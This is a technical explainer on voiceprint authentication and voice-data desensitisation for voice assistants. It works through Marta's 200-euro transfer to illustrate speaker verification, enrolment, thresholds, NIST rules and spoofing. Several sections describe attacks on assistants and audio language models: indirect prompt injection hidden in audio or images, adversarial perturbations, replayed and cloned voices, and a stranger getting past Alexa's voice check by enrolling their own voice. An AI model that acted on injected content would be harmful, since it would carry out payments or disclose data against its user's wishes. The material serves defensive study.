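# Voiceprint authentication and biometric desensitisation as defences against malicious audio and image input to voice assistants

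## How a voice assistant receives commands, and where the two defences sit

A voice assistant is software that accepts spoken requests and acts on them, for example by answering a question, switching on a lamp or moving money. Under voiceprint authentication, the assistant compares incoming speech with a voiceprint, a stored numerical summary of an enrolled person's voice, before it grants access or carries out a request. This comparison provides evidence about who is speaking. Biometric desensitisation alters or protects voice data so that somebody who obtains it is less likely to identify the speaker. Neither defence determines whether the assistant should carry out a particular instruction.

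### From sound to payment

Suppose a user, Marta, says "send 200 euros to Ana" to her phone. The microphone converts the sound wave into an electrical signal, which the device amplifies, filters and digitises. A small detector runs continuously, checking the signal for the wake word, the phrase that opens a request. When it detects the wake word, a speech recogniser converts the sound that follows into text. A language model extracts the intent (a transfer) and the details (200 euros, Ana) from the text and produces a tool call, which is a structured request to another program, here the bank's payment service. The service executes or rejects the call, and the assistant announces the result.

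USSLAB's *专题1 语音安全*, a set of lecture slides on voice security, divides the chain into much the same stages, using the example of opening curtains through an Amazon Echo. The slides mark weak points at four conversions: sound to signal, signal to text, signal to speaker identity, and text to intent. Voiceprint authentication takes place at the conversion from signal to speaker identity. It runs alongside the speech recogniser on the same sound, so the assistant gets two separate results, a string of words and a judgement about the voice. Desensitisation takes place outside the chain, wherever the assistant stores recordings and voiceprints or sends them to a server.

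*Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between making a tool call, such as a payment request, executing it, and checking that the intended change took place, since a service may reject a well-formed call or carry out only part of it. The paper also describes a "commitment boundary", the moment when a provisional reading of the speech becomes stored state, a plan or an executable request. Some recent systems prepare calls while the user is still talking, so if Marta says "send 200 euros to Ana, no, 20", the first figure may already be in a prepared transfer. Systems also fail without an attacker. In a benchmark cited in the paper, covering 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks, systems that process audio directly completed 31–51% of tasks at the first attempt with clean sound and 26–38% under realistic conditions.

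*From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways that voice assistants pass speech to a language model. Text-mediated systems first transcribe it with a recogniser, as described above. In "latent-bridging" systems such as Qwen-Audio, an audio encoder (a neural network that turns sound into vectors) feeds the language model through a learned adaptor. "Token-native" systems such as SpeechGPT cut speech into discrete units, which the model processes in sequence much as it processes pieces of words. A model that takes in sound directly, in either of these last two ways, is called an audio language model.

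The choice matters for security because a transcript drops tone, overlapping voices and whatever distinguishes one speaker from another. "Send 200 euros to Ana" yields the same string whether Marta said it or a television did, so the language model needs another component to identify the speaker. An audio language model receives those cues, though Xu and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees it will use them correctly, and its intermediate decisions are harder to inspect. It also gives attackers a new target, because a manipulated waveform can act directly on the language model rather than only on a recogniser in front of it. Much of the appeal is speed. In one comparison reported by Xu and colleagues, DuplexSLA, a model that handles speech and tool calls on a shared clock, scored 85.56% at 0.648 seconds, against 91.33% at 2.77 seconds for a chain of separate modules.

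Many assistants also accept camera pictures, screen contents or documents. Marta might photograph an invoice and say "pay this". *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that hide hostile content in an image while the accompanying text stays harmless. If Marta's invoice contained such an attack, her voice would still be genuine, and checking it would not reveal the hostile content.

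### Terms for the voice and for the attacks

*AI-Assisted Authentication* (2022) defines voiceprint authentication as validating a user's claimed identity by features extracted from the voice, and also calls it "speaker recognition". The second name is too broad for security purposes because it covers two tasks. Speaker verification checks whether a sample comes from one claimed person. Speaker identification compares the sample with many voiceprints to determine whose it is, for example which member of a household is speaking. Both require enrolment, an earlier session in which the system records a person and computes their voiceprint.

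Spoofing means presenting replayed, synthesised or converted speech as the live voice of an enrolled person. *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (2021) notes that specialists now call it a presentation attack.

A listener may not notice an adversarial perturbation, whereas spoofed speech is meant to sound like a particular person. Let x be a recording, written as a list of sample values, and let f be a model that maps recordings to outputs. The attacker computes a list of small changes δ such that f(x+δ) differs from f(x). The size of δ is limited, commonly by requiring that no single value change by more than some small ε. In the more dangerous version, the attacker chooses the wrong output in advance. The model f may be a speech recogniser, a speaker verifier or an audio language model, and a perturbation that defeats one may not defeat another.

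In prompt injection, which needs no miscalculation of this sort, the attacker places instructions in content that a language model processes, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Kong and colleagues call the injection direct when the attacker enters the instructions as a prompt, and indirect when they arrive in external material such as a web page or a retrieved document.

### What "desensitisation" means

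"Desensitisation" has a less settled meaning than the other terms. It is the usual English translation of 脱敏 (*tuomin*), which Chinese standards use in more than one sense. The Cyber Security Association of China's *隐私计算 脱敏算法能力评估技术要求* (2024), a draft standard for evaluating desensitisation algorithms, defines data desensitisation broadly, as processing that reduces or removes sensitive personal information. It defines a desensitisation *algorithm* more narrowly, as one whose output cannot be used to identify a person or be linked to them without additional information. China's national personal-information standard, GB/T 35273-2020, defines de-identification in nearly the same words. The draft's examples include an algorithm that adds random noise to voiceprint features, and others that round off the samples of a recording or delete a band of frequencies. Its worked evaluation uses a table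 of nine patients and no audio, so it is not evidence of how well any of these algorithms hides a speaker.

According to the Internet Society of China's *匿名化技术互联网应用指南* (2025), a guide to anonymisation for internet companies, the industry's definitions of anonymisation, de-identification, pseudonymisation and desensitisation are blurred and overlap. The guide distinguishes anonymisation, after which nobody can identify the person or restore the original data, from de-identification, after which identifying the person requires extra information. In its example of cleaning text for a language model, desensitisation means replacing names and telephone numbers with substitutes or asterisks, which English-speaking engineers would call masking.

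In Marta's request, replacing "Ana" with asterisks in a saved transcript is masking. Storing the recording under a code number, with the key kept elsewhere, is a step towards de-identification, although her voice may still identify her. The recording would be anonymised only if nobody could trace it back to her.

The legal consequences differ too. Anonymous information falls outside the UK's data-protection regulation, according to the *Glossary* of the ICO, the country's privacy regulator, and the Internet Society's guide gives the same rule for Chinese law. Newer privacy laws tend to add a middle category for de-identified or pseudonymised data, according to APPA's *個人資料匿名化入門指南* (2025), an introductory guide from Asia-Pacific privacy authorities. Much of this guidance is hard to apply to voice. A Beijing draft standard, *数据匿名化处理技术要求*, excludes unstructured data, which ordinarily includes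 sound recordings. However, China has a national standard specifically for voiceprints, GB/T 41807-2022, which Code of China lists as *Security requirements of voiceprint recognition data*. It has been in force since 1 May 2023.

Desensitisation of voice data covers two kinds of technique. Voice anonymisation changes the speech signal to hide who is speaking while keeping the words. Template protection stores a voiceprint in a form that is meant to resist reconstruction of the voice, but that software can still match and the operator can replace after a leak. "Voice anonymisation" is a technical label, and speech altered this way does not automatically meet the legal test for anonymisation.

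### Four questions about one request

Before the 200 euros are transferred from Marta's account, the assistant has to determine who spoke, whether the speech was live, whether the speaker was addressing the device, and whether the request is permitted.

*Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) shows formally why identity and liveness are separate. The speaker check computes

ASV(x, U) = h(g(x), g(DB(U))),

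where x is the incoming audio, U the claimed identity, DB(U) the voiceprint on file for that identity, g a function that extracts features, and h a rule that returns accept or reject. The spoofing countermeasure, a detector for replayed or machine-made speech, computes

CM(x) = h′(g′(x)),

with its own features and its own rule. No U appears in the second formula. The countermeasure judges the sound alone, whoever the speaker may be, so a live stranger should pass it and fail the speaker check. A good recording of Marta may do the reverse.

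The wake word is a crude way to tell whether someone is addressing the device, since anybody can say it. In January 2017 a television presenter quoted a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Amazon's Alexa, and the broadcast triggered orders on viewers' devices. Later systems use the sound of speech to estimate whether it was meant for the device. Wang and colleagues cite SELMA as an example, a single model that detects the wake word, makes this estimate and recognises speech.

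Whether a voice assistant should allow an operation depends on the source of the sound and its intended addressee, but also on the operation and the context. Wang and colleagues model this with two functions. Given a sound x in a context c, a function G estimates the source and the intended addressee, (ŝ, d̂) = G(x, c). A policy P then determines whether to allow an operation u, â = P(ŝ, d̂, u, c), where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Let a be the result of the same policy when it is given the true source and addressee. A security failure occurs when â = 1 and a = 0.

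If a loudspeaker plays a clone of Marta's voice, ŝ is wrong. If Marta is reading a message aloud to a friend and the assistant takes it as an order, ŝ is right and d̂ is wrong. The definition has a gap because it assumes the policy is correct. If the bank's rule lets anyone in the household send any sum, a equals 1 and a transfer Marta objects to does not count as a failure under the formula. Xu and colleagues describe the limit of the voice check: "Recognition is evidence about who spoke; it is not authorization to act." There is little evidence on how the pieces behave together because, as Wang and colleagues found, researchers have mostly studied spoofing, the choice of intended speaker and indirect injection as separate problems.

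### Who attacks, and from where

Attackers differ in what they can reach.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Where the assistant goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the room | Their own live voice | Identity, address or permission |
| Loudspeaker | Recorded, synthetic or perturbed sound near the microphone | Liveness, and often identity |
| Remote caller | Speech over a telephone line or in an online meeting | Identity and liveness, or permission |
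| Author of a media file | Sound, image or text that the user asks the assistant to process | Permission: content passes for an instruction |
| Thief of stored voice data | Recordings, voiceprints or internal speech data | No command is needed; the loss is the speaker's privacy |

A loudspeaker attack can be inaudible. Wang and colleagues review commands that reach the microphone by ultrasound, through solid surfaces or by light, and report that success depends on the device, its calibration and the conditions of delivery. According to *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics*, voice can be the only biometric available on the telephone. This gives a remote caller an advantage over someone in the room, because the system has no face or fingerprint to check when a voice imitation is convincing.

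The person who made a media file may never come near the device. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) assumes an attacker who controls only audio data. That attacker might speak in a meeting that an AI note-taker records, or plant a clip in a web page or chat message that an assistant later retrieves on its own. The enrolled user may have spoken the original request live, so a speaker check on that request would correctly accept it.

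Some thieves of voice data search databases of supposedly anonymous speakers for a target, according to Biometric Update's *Research into protections against speech analysis privacy threats maturing rapidly*, and others extract private details such as health information from recordings. Xu and colleagues cite a finding that the discrete speech units inside an audio language model can reveal identity even when the transcript looks harmless, so deleting the audio may not be enough.

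Some defences do not use voiceprints. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), which deals with hostile audio that plays while the user is talking, assumes a defence with no enrolled voices, for two reasons. Many assistants serve passing or multiple users, for whom enrolment is impractical, and spoofing makes speaker recognition too weak to serve as a firm boundary. The first reason applies most strongly in a hotel lobby or a hired car. Enrolment is much better suited to a personal phone with one owner.

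### Different aims, different defences

In their survey, Kong and colleagues sort defences by the risk each addresses. They discuss voiceprints, along with faces and gesture patterns, under countermeasures for privacy leakage. They recommend that developers collect no more of this data than the task needs and process it with differential privacy (calibrated random noise that limits what anyone can infer about one person) or k-anonymity (making each record indistinguishable from at least k−1 others). These measures are meant to reduce the risk that somebody reconstructs an identity.

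In its section on attacks through sound and images, the survey recommends cleaning the image, filtering or transforming the audio so that hidden commands fail, and checking whether the different inputs agree in meaning. It does not list speaker verification among these defences, and it mentions speaker authentication only as something that hostile audio may bypass.

The division is sound, although the privacy advice is less tested than the survey's confident wording suggests. IdentityDP, which the survey cites in support, anonymises faces rather than voices. K-anonymity was developed for tables, and the Internet Society of China's guide recommends it for tables, with groups of at least 3 matching records for use inside an organisation, 5 for sharing outside it and 20 for publication. A voiceprint is a long list of continuous numbers that hardly ever matches another exactly, so k-anonymity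 would need considerable adaptation to work on voiceprints.

Adding noise to every voiceprint on a server would not stop a hostile clip from reaching the language model, and verifying Marta's voice does not keep her recordings safe from a thief. The two defences are related, though, because a thief could use stolen recordings to clone her voice, and the clone might later pass the speaker check. Desensitising the stored copies prevents them from being used this way, but an attacker could still use speech that Marta has already posted online.

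## How speaker verification accepts or rejects a voice

A speaker verifier turns each recording into a list of numbers, measures how similar that list is to the claimed person's voiceprint, and accepts the speaker if the similarity reaches a threshold that the manufacturer chose. The verifier can't require an exact match because nobody says the same words identically twice, and a cold, a cheap microphone or an echoing kitchen alters the sound further.

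### From recordings to a voiceprint

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood et al., 2025) divides the process into training, enrolment and recognition. Training happens at the developer's premises, before Marta buys her phone. Engineers feed a neural network recordings of thousands of people and adjust it until it can tell which of them is speaking. VoxCeleb2, a common training set, holds more than a million utterances by 5,994 speakers, taken from online videos. They then discard the network's last layer, which identifies the training speakers, and use the output of the layer before it as the speaker embedding, a vector of fixed length, commonly a few hundred numbers. Embeddings of the same voice lie closer together than embeddings of different voices. Marta was not among the training speakers, so the method works for her only if the differences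 the network learned also separate new voices.

At enrolment the user reads a few phrases aloud. Software cuts each recording into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and measures the energy in a set of frequency bands within each frame. From these measurements a neural network computes a feature vector for every frame, then pools the vectors over time into one embedding for the whole recording. Pooling makes a two-second phrase and a ten-second phrase directly comparable. However, Nam, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpeakerLLM* that it can suppress fine detail such as pitch, brightness of tone and recording conditions.

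Several enrolment phrases give several embeddings, e₁ to eₙ. A common way to combine them is to scale each one to length 1 and take the average:

v = (1/n) · (e₁/‖e₁‖ + … + eₙ/‖eₙ‖),

where ‖e‖ is the length of the vector e. The result v is Marta's voiceprint. Averaging dilutes a cough or an odd intonation in one phrase. It does nothing about a peculiarity that all the phrases share, such as the echo of the room in which she recorded them.

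### The score and the threshold

When someone later claims to be Marta, the verifier computes an embedding e of the new speech and compares it with v. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

s(e, v) = (e · v) / (‖e‖ ‖v‖),

where e · v is the sum of the products of matching entries. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

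Suppose embeddings had only two entries and Marta's voiceprint was (0.7, 0.7). A new recording of her gives (0.9, 0.5), and one of a stranger gives (0.9, −0.3). Her score is 0.98 / (0.99 × 1.03), or about 0.96. The stranger's is 0.42 / (0.99 × 0.95), or about 0.45. The verifier accepts any score at or above a threshold τ, so with τ = 0.60 it accepts Marta and rejects the stranger.

Over many attempts, genuine and impostor scores overlap. Marta with a sore throat may score 0.55, and her sister may score 0.65. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor attempts that score at or above the threshold τ, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that score below it. Raising τ reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. Researchers use it to compare verifiers with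 one number, but manufacturers can set a different threshold.

Dedicated verifiers have improved a great deal by this measure. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the progress on VoxCeleb1, a collection of more than 100,000 utterances by 1,251 celebrities. The i-vector, an older statistical method, had an EER of 8.8% on the collection's original test list. ECAPA-TDNN, a neural network that gives more weight to the most informative frequency channels and combines features over several time scales, lowered this to about 0.8%.

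The table applies such percentages to an example day in Marta's kitchen. All its numbers are illustrative. It assumes that each day the microphone picks up 200 stray utterances from visitors and the television, the assistant checks each one against Marta's voiceprint, and Marta gives 30 commands.

| Threshold τ | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Stray utterances accepted | Marta refused |
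|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 1% | 2 a day | once every 3 days |
| 0.60 | 0.1% | 3% | 1 every 5 days | about once a day |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 10% | 1 every 50 days | 3 times a day |

In the middle row, the imaginary verifier makes 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 false acceptances and 30 × 0.03 = 0.9 refusals a day. Its EER is 1%, reached at the top row's setting, where it would accept two strangers a day. If a manufacturer wants almost no false acceptances, its assistant will keep refusing the owner.

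In practice, errors would be spread less evenly across speakers than the averages suggest. Most voices on television sound nothing like Marta's and would hardly ever pass, whereas her sister might pass one time in five. According to GearBrain, a consumer technology site, Google warned in the Google Assistant era that somebody with a similar voice might be able to access a user's personal results. An average false acceptance rate is a poor measure of the risk from a person with a similar voice, who may well live in the same house.

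### One phrase or any words, one check or many

In fixed-phrase (text-dependent) verification, Marta enrols with a particular phrase and repeats it each time. Because the words match, most of the difference between two recordings comes from the voice, and a short sample can be enough. Free-speech (text-independent) verification accepts any words, so the embedding has to stay stable whatever she says, which is harder. Kamel and colleagues note that a fixed phrase is vulnerable to replay, because an attacker needs a recording of only those words, but that developers can counter this by prompting for new words each time. They identify free-speech systems as the main target of adversarial perturbations.

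A wake word is a convenient fixed phrase, but it often lasts only about a second, and verifiers built for free speech are less accurate on short samples. *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ECAPA-TDNN, one such verifier, judged 95.6% of pairs correctly when the recordings lasted more than six seconds, and 78.8% when they lasted less than two. A verifier trained on one wake word should do better than 78.8%, because the words don't vary.

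If the assistant scores only the wake word, it has no evidence about who speaks the rest of the request. Marta could say "Hey Siri" and her nephew could finish the sentence. Continuous checking addresses this by scoring the speech throughout the request or conversation, but each extra check is another chance to wrongly refuse the real user. If each check wrongly refused Marta 3% of the time and the errors were independent, she would have a 26% chance of at least one refusal in ten checks (1 − 0.97¹⁰). A system can reduce this risk by pooling evidence across the conversation instead of treating each score as final, but it then reacts more slowly when a new person starts talking.

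Kamel and colleagues describe a compromise used in deployed systems, which check the user's free speech passively during routine use and then ask for a prompted phrase for a high-value transaction. They add that passive checking exposes more of the user's speech to interception and imitation.

### What commercial assistants restrict by voice

The large manufacturers present voice matching mainly as personalisation. On its help page, Google lists three purposes for account-level Voice Match, its voiceprint feature: telling people apart so that answers can be more personal, allowing hands-free use through "Hey Google", and improving recognition in noisy places. Keeping other people out is a side effect of telling people apart.

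That side effect depends on the settings. Google's *Allow personal results on your speakers & displays* explains that with Voice Match on, the assistant withholds results from Gmail, Calendar and Photos when it does not recognise the voice as the owner's. Turning Voice Match off also turns off personal results, but the owner can turn them back on without it, and anybody in the room can then obtain them. A smart display may also show calendar events unprompted, without a voice check. The same controls exist for Google Assistant and its successor, Gemini for Home. According to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*, guests can still ask for music or a YouTube video, which the assistant plays through the account of the first person who enrolled.

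Amazon ties more features to the voice, including purchases. Its *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* lists personal messages, calendar entries, reminders and music settings, and says that a household can limit shopping to recognised members. This limit applies only if the account holder selects "Only recognized voices" in the Alexa app, and *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* says that it does not cover Kindle books, Audible, Prime videos, Alexa skills or Amazon Pay transactions. The setting could therefore stop an unrecognised guest from ordering a kettle but not from buying an e-book. For Alexa+, the generative-AI version, *Introducing Alexa in the UK* says that voice and visual ID recognise household members and tailor the responses, which again describes personalisation.

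Apple relies more on a second device. Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini* describes how HomePod recognises up to six users by voice and gives each access to their music library, the Find My service and "secure accessories" such as door locks. Users who also turn on Personal Requests can send and read messages, make calls and check their calendar. For some requests, the HomePod notifies the user's iPhone and waits for the user to authenticate there. *Set up voice recognition and Personal Requests* explains that, by default, the user also receives a notification after a Personal Request has gone through, which would help Marta notice misuse but not prevent it. Siri sometimes asks who is speaking, and Apple tells users that they can answer with their name. Apple does not explain there whether the spoken name alone opens Personal Requests, which would mean accepting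 a claimed identity without voice evidence.

Jadhav (2026), in *Apple HomePod mini 2 uses voice biometrics to personalize Siri AI*, reports that the new speaker also distinguishes up to six people and links a request to the recognised person's messages, calendar, reminders and music preferences. Jadhav (2026), in *Apple plans face and voice recognition for smart home hub*, reports that the planned hub would use face and voice recognition for personalisation and rely on the iPhone for stronger authentication.

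None of these help pages gives a false acceptance or false rejection rate, so buyers cannot tell where the thresholds are set. 9to5Mac's *Please send help for HomePod's 'I'm not sure who is speaking' bug* describes HomePods that often answer Personal Requests with that sentence. Frequent false rejections could explain this, but so could a software fault unrelated to the threshold.

### What the assistants reveal without checking

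Researchers at Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid and their colleagues tested an Apple HomePod mini, an Amazon Echo Show 5 and a Google Home Mini in a quiet living room (Palacios-Castrillo, Palacios et al., *Analysis of the security and privacy of smart personal assistants*, June 2026). They spoke or played commands from within a metre, starting with harmless requests such as playing music and moving on to ones involving home addresses, contacts, purchases and calls.

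In the first round, the researchers tested the devices with no voice enrolled. The HomePod behaved as they thought it should and disclosed nothing personal. The Echo revealed the home address and placed an order on Amazon without verification, not even a message to the owner's phone. The Google device disclosed private information about the user and the user's contacts. According to the paper's later summary, devices without an enrolled voice carry out only harmless commands, which does not fit these results for Amazon and Google.

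The researchers then enrolled an owner and had one person say the wake word and another say the request. All three devices checked the voice only on the wake word, so once the owner had said it, anyone could complete the request, even a sensitive one. When a stranger said the wake word, the devices refused sensitive commands, and the HomePod offered authentication with Face ID or a passcode on the iPhone.

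On the Echo, a stranger could get round the check without imitating anyone. When someone with an unregistered voice asked "who am I?", the device replied with the account holder's name and an invitation to enrol by saying "learn my voice". The researchers found that this person could then register and launch commands. Even an accurate verifier cannot stop this, because the stranger's voice now matches a voiceprint on the account. Enrolment therefore has to be at least as secure as the check that depends on it.

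The study's evidence is stronger on how the devices work than on their error rates. In one series the devices recognised the owner in all 50 trials, but that result is statistically compatible with a false rejection rate of up to about 6%, and it came from one voice in a silent room. The HomePod ran software version 16.6, from 2023, so current products may behave differently. The devices also accepted some of the recordings and cloned voices that the researchers played to them.

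### What NIST requires of biometrics

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is much stricter. Its guideline SP 800-63B-4 (July 2025) sets out how people should prove who they are when they log in to US government online services. Makers of home speakers do not have to follow it, but it shows what a demanding authority expects from a biometric check.

NIST requires a biometric system to have a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups, tested with impostors who make no effort to imitate anyone. It also recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. For a single comparison, these two rates correspond to false acceptance and false rejection. The threshold must be fixed, since NIST considers it infeasible to change it for each group. In the illustrative table, a threshold of τ = 0.70 would meet the false match requirement but miss the recommended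 false non-match rate, because it refuses 10% of genuine attempts.

NIST allows even an accurate biometric only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone that holds a cryptographic key, and the service must always offer a non-biometric alternative. NIST requires detection of presentation attacks for faces and recommends it for irises and fingerprints, and testing should show that fewer than 7% of such attacks succeed. After five failed attempts in a row, or ten if the system has attack detection, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before allowing each further attempt. After 50 failures, or 100 with attack detection, it must switch the biometric off.

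The NIST guideline prohibits voice biometrics: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." NIST gives no reason alongside this sentence, but its general reasons for limiting biometrics apply especially to voice. A false match rate does not account for active impersonation. Biometric characteristics are not secrets, and others can often obtain them online or without consent. Unlike her password, which stays hidden until she reveals it, Marta's voice is exposed in every phone call.

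Two of the rules also show that the login model fits an always-listening assistant poorly. A login page can count failed attempts because each one is deliberate, but a smart speaker in a kitchen picks up hundreds of sentences that nobody meant as an attempt. If it counted them as failures, a television could lock the owner out. NIST also warns that presenting a biometric does not always establish intent. For example, a phone camera may capture the owner's face while they are doing something else. In such cases NIST requires an explicit act, such as pressing a button. An overheard voice seems a close parallel.

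Voice matching can still be useful for choosing a playlist or keeping a calendar private from guests, despite the ban on using it for government logins. For Marta's transfer of 200 euros, though, NIST's position is that a voice match should not count as an authentication factor, even alongside her phone.

### Whether an audio language model can be the verifier

An audio language model receives the sound of the voice, so a developer could try asking it whether the speaker is Marta instead of using a separate verifier. Ren and colleagues tested this in 2025 with Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and Step-Audio 2, three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They paired recordings from the VoxCeleb1, 3D-Speaker and CN-Celeb collections and chose difficult pairs, such as two people of the same sex or one person recorded more than ten years apart. In half the pairs, both recordings were of the same person,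 so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers presented the two recordings. The best method overall was to join them with a second of silence in between and ask how many speakers the clip contained. With this method, Kimi-Audio reached 70.2% on the pairs designed around gender and 73.6% on recordings longer than six seconds. Its accuracy fell to 52.7% when the recording device varied and to 53.7% on recordings shorter than two seconds, both little better than guessing. When the researchers overlaid the two voices, all three models stayed close to 50%.

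Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi-Audio on 9 million pairs, adjusting only 18 million parameters. Its accuracy on recordings longer than six seconds rose considerably, to 89.5%, compared with 95.6% for ECAPA-TDNN, a dedicated verifier. On recordings shorter than two seconds, Kimi-Audio scored 80.9% and ECAPA-TDNN 78.8%. The short-recording result is relevant to wake words, but both systems were still wrong on about one pair in five.

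The fine-tuned model also did well at checking the speaker and the words together. On LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, it got both right in 98.87% of cases, compared with 98.83% for the speech recogniser Whisper chained with ECAPA-TDNN. The researchers formed the test pairs at random, so the pairs probably included many different speakers who sounded nothing alike.

Accuracy is a limited measure here because it relies on a single yes-or-no answer, with no threshold to adjust. Thebaud and colleagues therefore asked models to score their confidence, from 0 to 100, that two recordings came from the same person, and computed EERs from the scores. They used three VoxCeleb1 test lists, the hardest of which contains only same-sex pairs. They also built a verifier, SA-TinyLLaMA, shown in the second row.

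| System | EER, original list | EER, extended list | EER, hard list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN (dedicated verifier) | 0.89% | 0.45% | 0.96% |
| SA-TinyLLaMA (given ECAPA embeddings) | 1.87% | 1.03% | 2.20% |
| GPT-4o audio | 22.62% | 21.88% | 38.91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 37.01% | 34.83% | 45.43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.15% | 37.09% | 47.55% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 43.58% | 43.02% | 43.93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.13% | 45.64% | 44.26% |

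Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The best general model, GPT-4o audio, had about 25 times the error rate of the dedicated verifier on the original list. At its equal-error threshold, it would accept about 45 of the 200 stray utterances in Marta's kitchen each day as hers. A sixth general model, Audio Flamingo 3, gave no usable answer in 76% of trials, so its error rate is hard to interpret.

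GPT-4o audio seems to have relied on broad traits that millions of people share. It named the speaker's sex correctly 97% of the time, and its EER rose from about 22% to 39% on the hard list, where sex no longer separated the pairs. No model used more than 16 different scores, so an operator would have few thresholds to choose from. The prompt may be partly responsible for the weak results, since a model could hold information about the speaker that asking for a confidence score fails to bring out. Newer models may also do better, though Gemini 3 Flash did not consistently improve on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

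To build SA-TinyLLaMA, Thebaud and colleagues kept ECAPA-TDNN unchanged and passed its embeddings through a small learned layer into TinyLLaMA, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. They trained the combination to answer "Yes" or "No" and used log(p(Yes)/p(No)) as the score, where p is the probability the model assigns to each answer. The score varies continuously, so an operator can set a threshold on it.

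The combination comes close to ECAPA-TDNN, but its error rates are a little over twice as high on every list. The language model can use the identity evidence, but some of that evidence is lost in the process. The method is also sensitive to changes in the training setup and the language model. When the researchers trained only the connecting layer and left the language model fixed, the EER on the original list rose to 5.48%. When they substituted Ministral3, a model three times the size, it rose to 14.76%, and they could not explain why.

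SpeakerLLM, by Nam and colleagues, likewise starts from a dedicated speaker network, which it leaves unchanged. It passes the pooled embedding and the frame-by-frame features to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. On VoxCeleb1's original list, the basic version classified 96.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 54.0% to 65.2% for three general audio models. A second version reached 97.1%. It describes the recording conditions, then compares the speakers' apparent sex, age, regional background and voice quality before deciding whether the voices match.

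The errors behind that average were uneven, as the second version wrongly rejected about 1% of matching pairs but wrongly accepted 4.8% of different speakers. It accepted 20% of different speakers with similar profiles, such as two sisters of similar age, who are the people most likely to be confused at home. In Marta's kitchen, the 4.8% rate would let through nearly ten stray utterances a day. An operator could not reduce that number by raising the threshold, because the system outputs a verdict in words and no calibrated score. Nam and colleagues suggest connecting it to a conventional scoring system where a threshold is needed.

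The written explanation is a weak basis for an audit, though Marta could use it to learn that background noise probably caused a refusal. The system's summary of whether two profiles agreed matched the reference label in 63.6% of cases, while always giving the most common label would have matched in 52.9%. Nam and colleagues also say that they measured agreement with the labels used in training and did not test whether the stated evidence caused the verdict.

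These results favour keeping a dedicated verifier in an assistant built today, and applying a threshold to its score outside the language model. The model can still receive the outcome and use it to address Marta by name. All three studies used ordinary recordings of real people, so even the best error rates apply only to strangers who were not trying to sound like someone else.

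## Imitating the enrolled speaker

The error rates of dedicated verifiers apply to strangers who speak in their own voices. To pass as Marta, an attacker needs sound whose embedding is close enough to her voiceprint for the score to reach the threshold τ. Recordings and computer-generated speech work far better for this than an impression of her. Kamel and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Hautamäki and colleagues in which professional impersonators raised the false acceptance rate of older verifiers only from 9.03% to 11.61%.

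### Replaying a recording

An attacker who replays Marta's voice needs a recording of her and either a loudspeaker or a way to feed audio straight into a call or an app. The verifier receives her real speech with some distortion from the playback equipment, so the embedding is close to her voiceprint, as it is when she speaks in person. The score formula has no term for whether the speaker is present. The first documented attack on a voice authentication system, in the 1990s, was a replay.

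The words a thief needs on the recording depend on which part of the request the device checks. A fixed wake word is easy to record, because Marta says it many times a day. The home devices that Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues tested checked the voice only on the wake word. A thief who got a replayed wake word past them could therefore speak the rest of the command in any voice. A verifier that scores the whole request is harder to fool with a replay, because a recording contains only what Marta has said.

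Editing a recording partly removes that limit. With a genuine recording of "send 200 euros to Ana", an attacker could replace only the name with synthetic speech. Kamel and colleagues call such clips partial fakes. They report that Alali and colleagues (2025) found both listeners and verifiers highly susceptible to them but did not test noisy conditions.

### Synthesising or converting a voice

*De-AntiFake* (2025) describes the two main ways to clone a voice. In text-to-speech, the attacker types a sentence, and a model combines it with a speaker embedding of the target to produce acoustic features, which a second network turns into sound. In voice conversion, the attacker speaks the sentence, and the model keeps the words but replaces the timbre with the target's. If conversion runs fast enough, the attacker can hold a conversation in the target's voice and answer unexpected questions.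 Recent "zero-shot" systems can clone the voices of people who were not in their training data.

Both methods require a sample of Marta's speech but no knowledge of the verifier, which receives new sentences in an artificial copy of her voice. The cloning model works from a speaker embedding, a summary of her voice much like the one the verifier computes. So if the cloned speech reproduces this summary well, it will tend to get a high score from the verifier, even if it sounds odd to a listener.

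A voice clone made from a single sentence of speech can get a high score. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025) cloned each participant's voice from one sentence, from 16 sentences, from everything the participant had recorded, and from the sentence to be imitated. ERes2NetV2, a dedicated verifier, scored every clone above 0.70. How many would pass depends on the threshold the operator sets.

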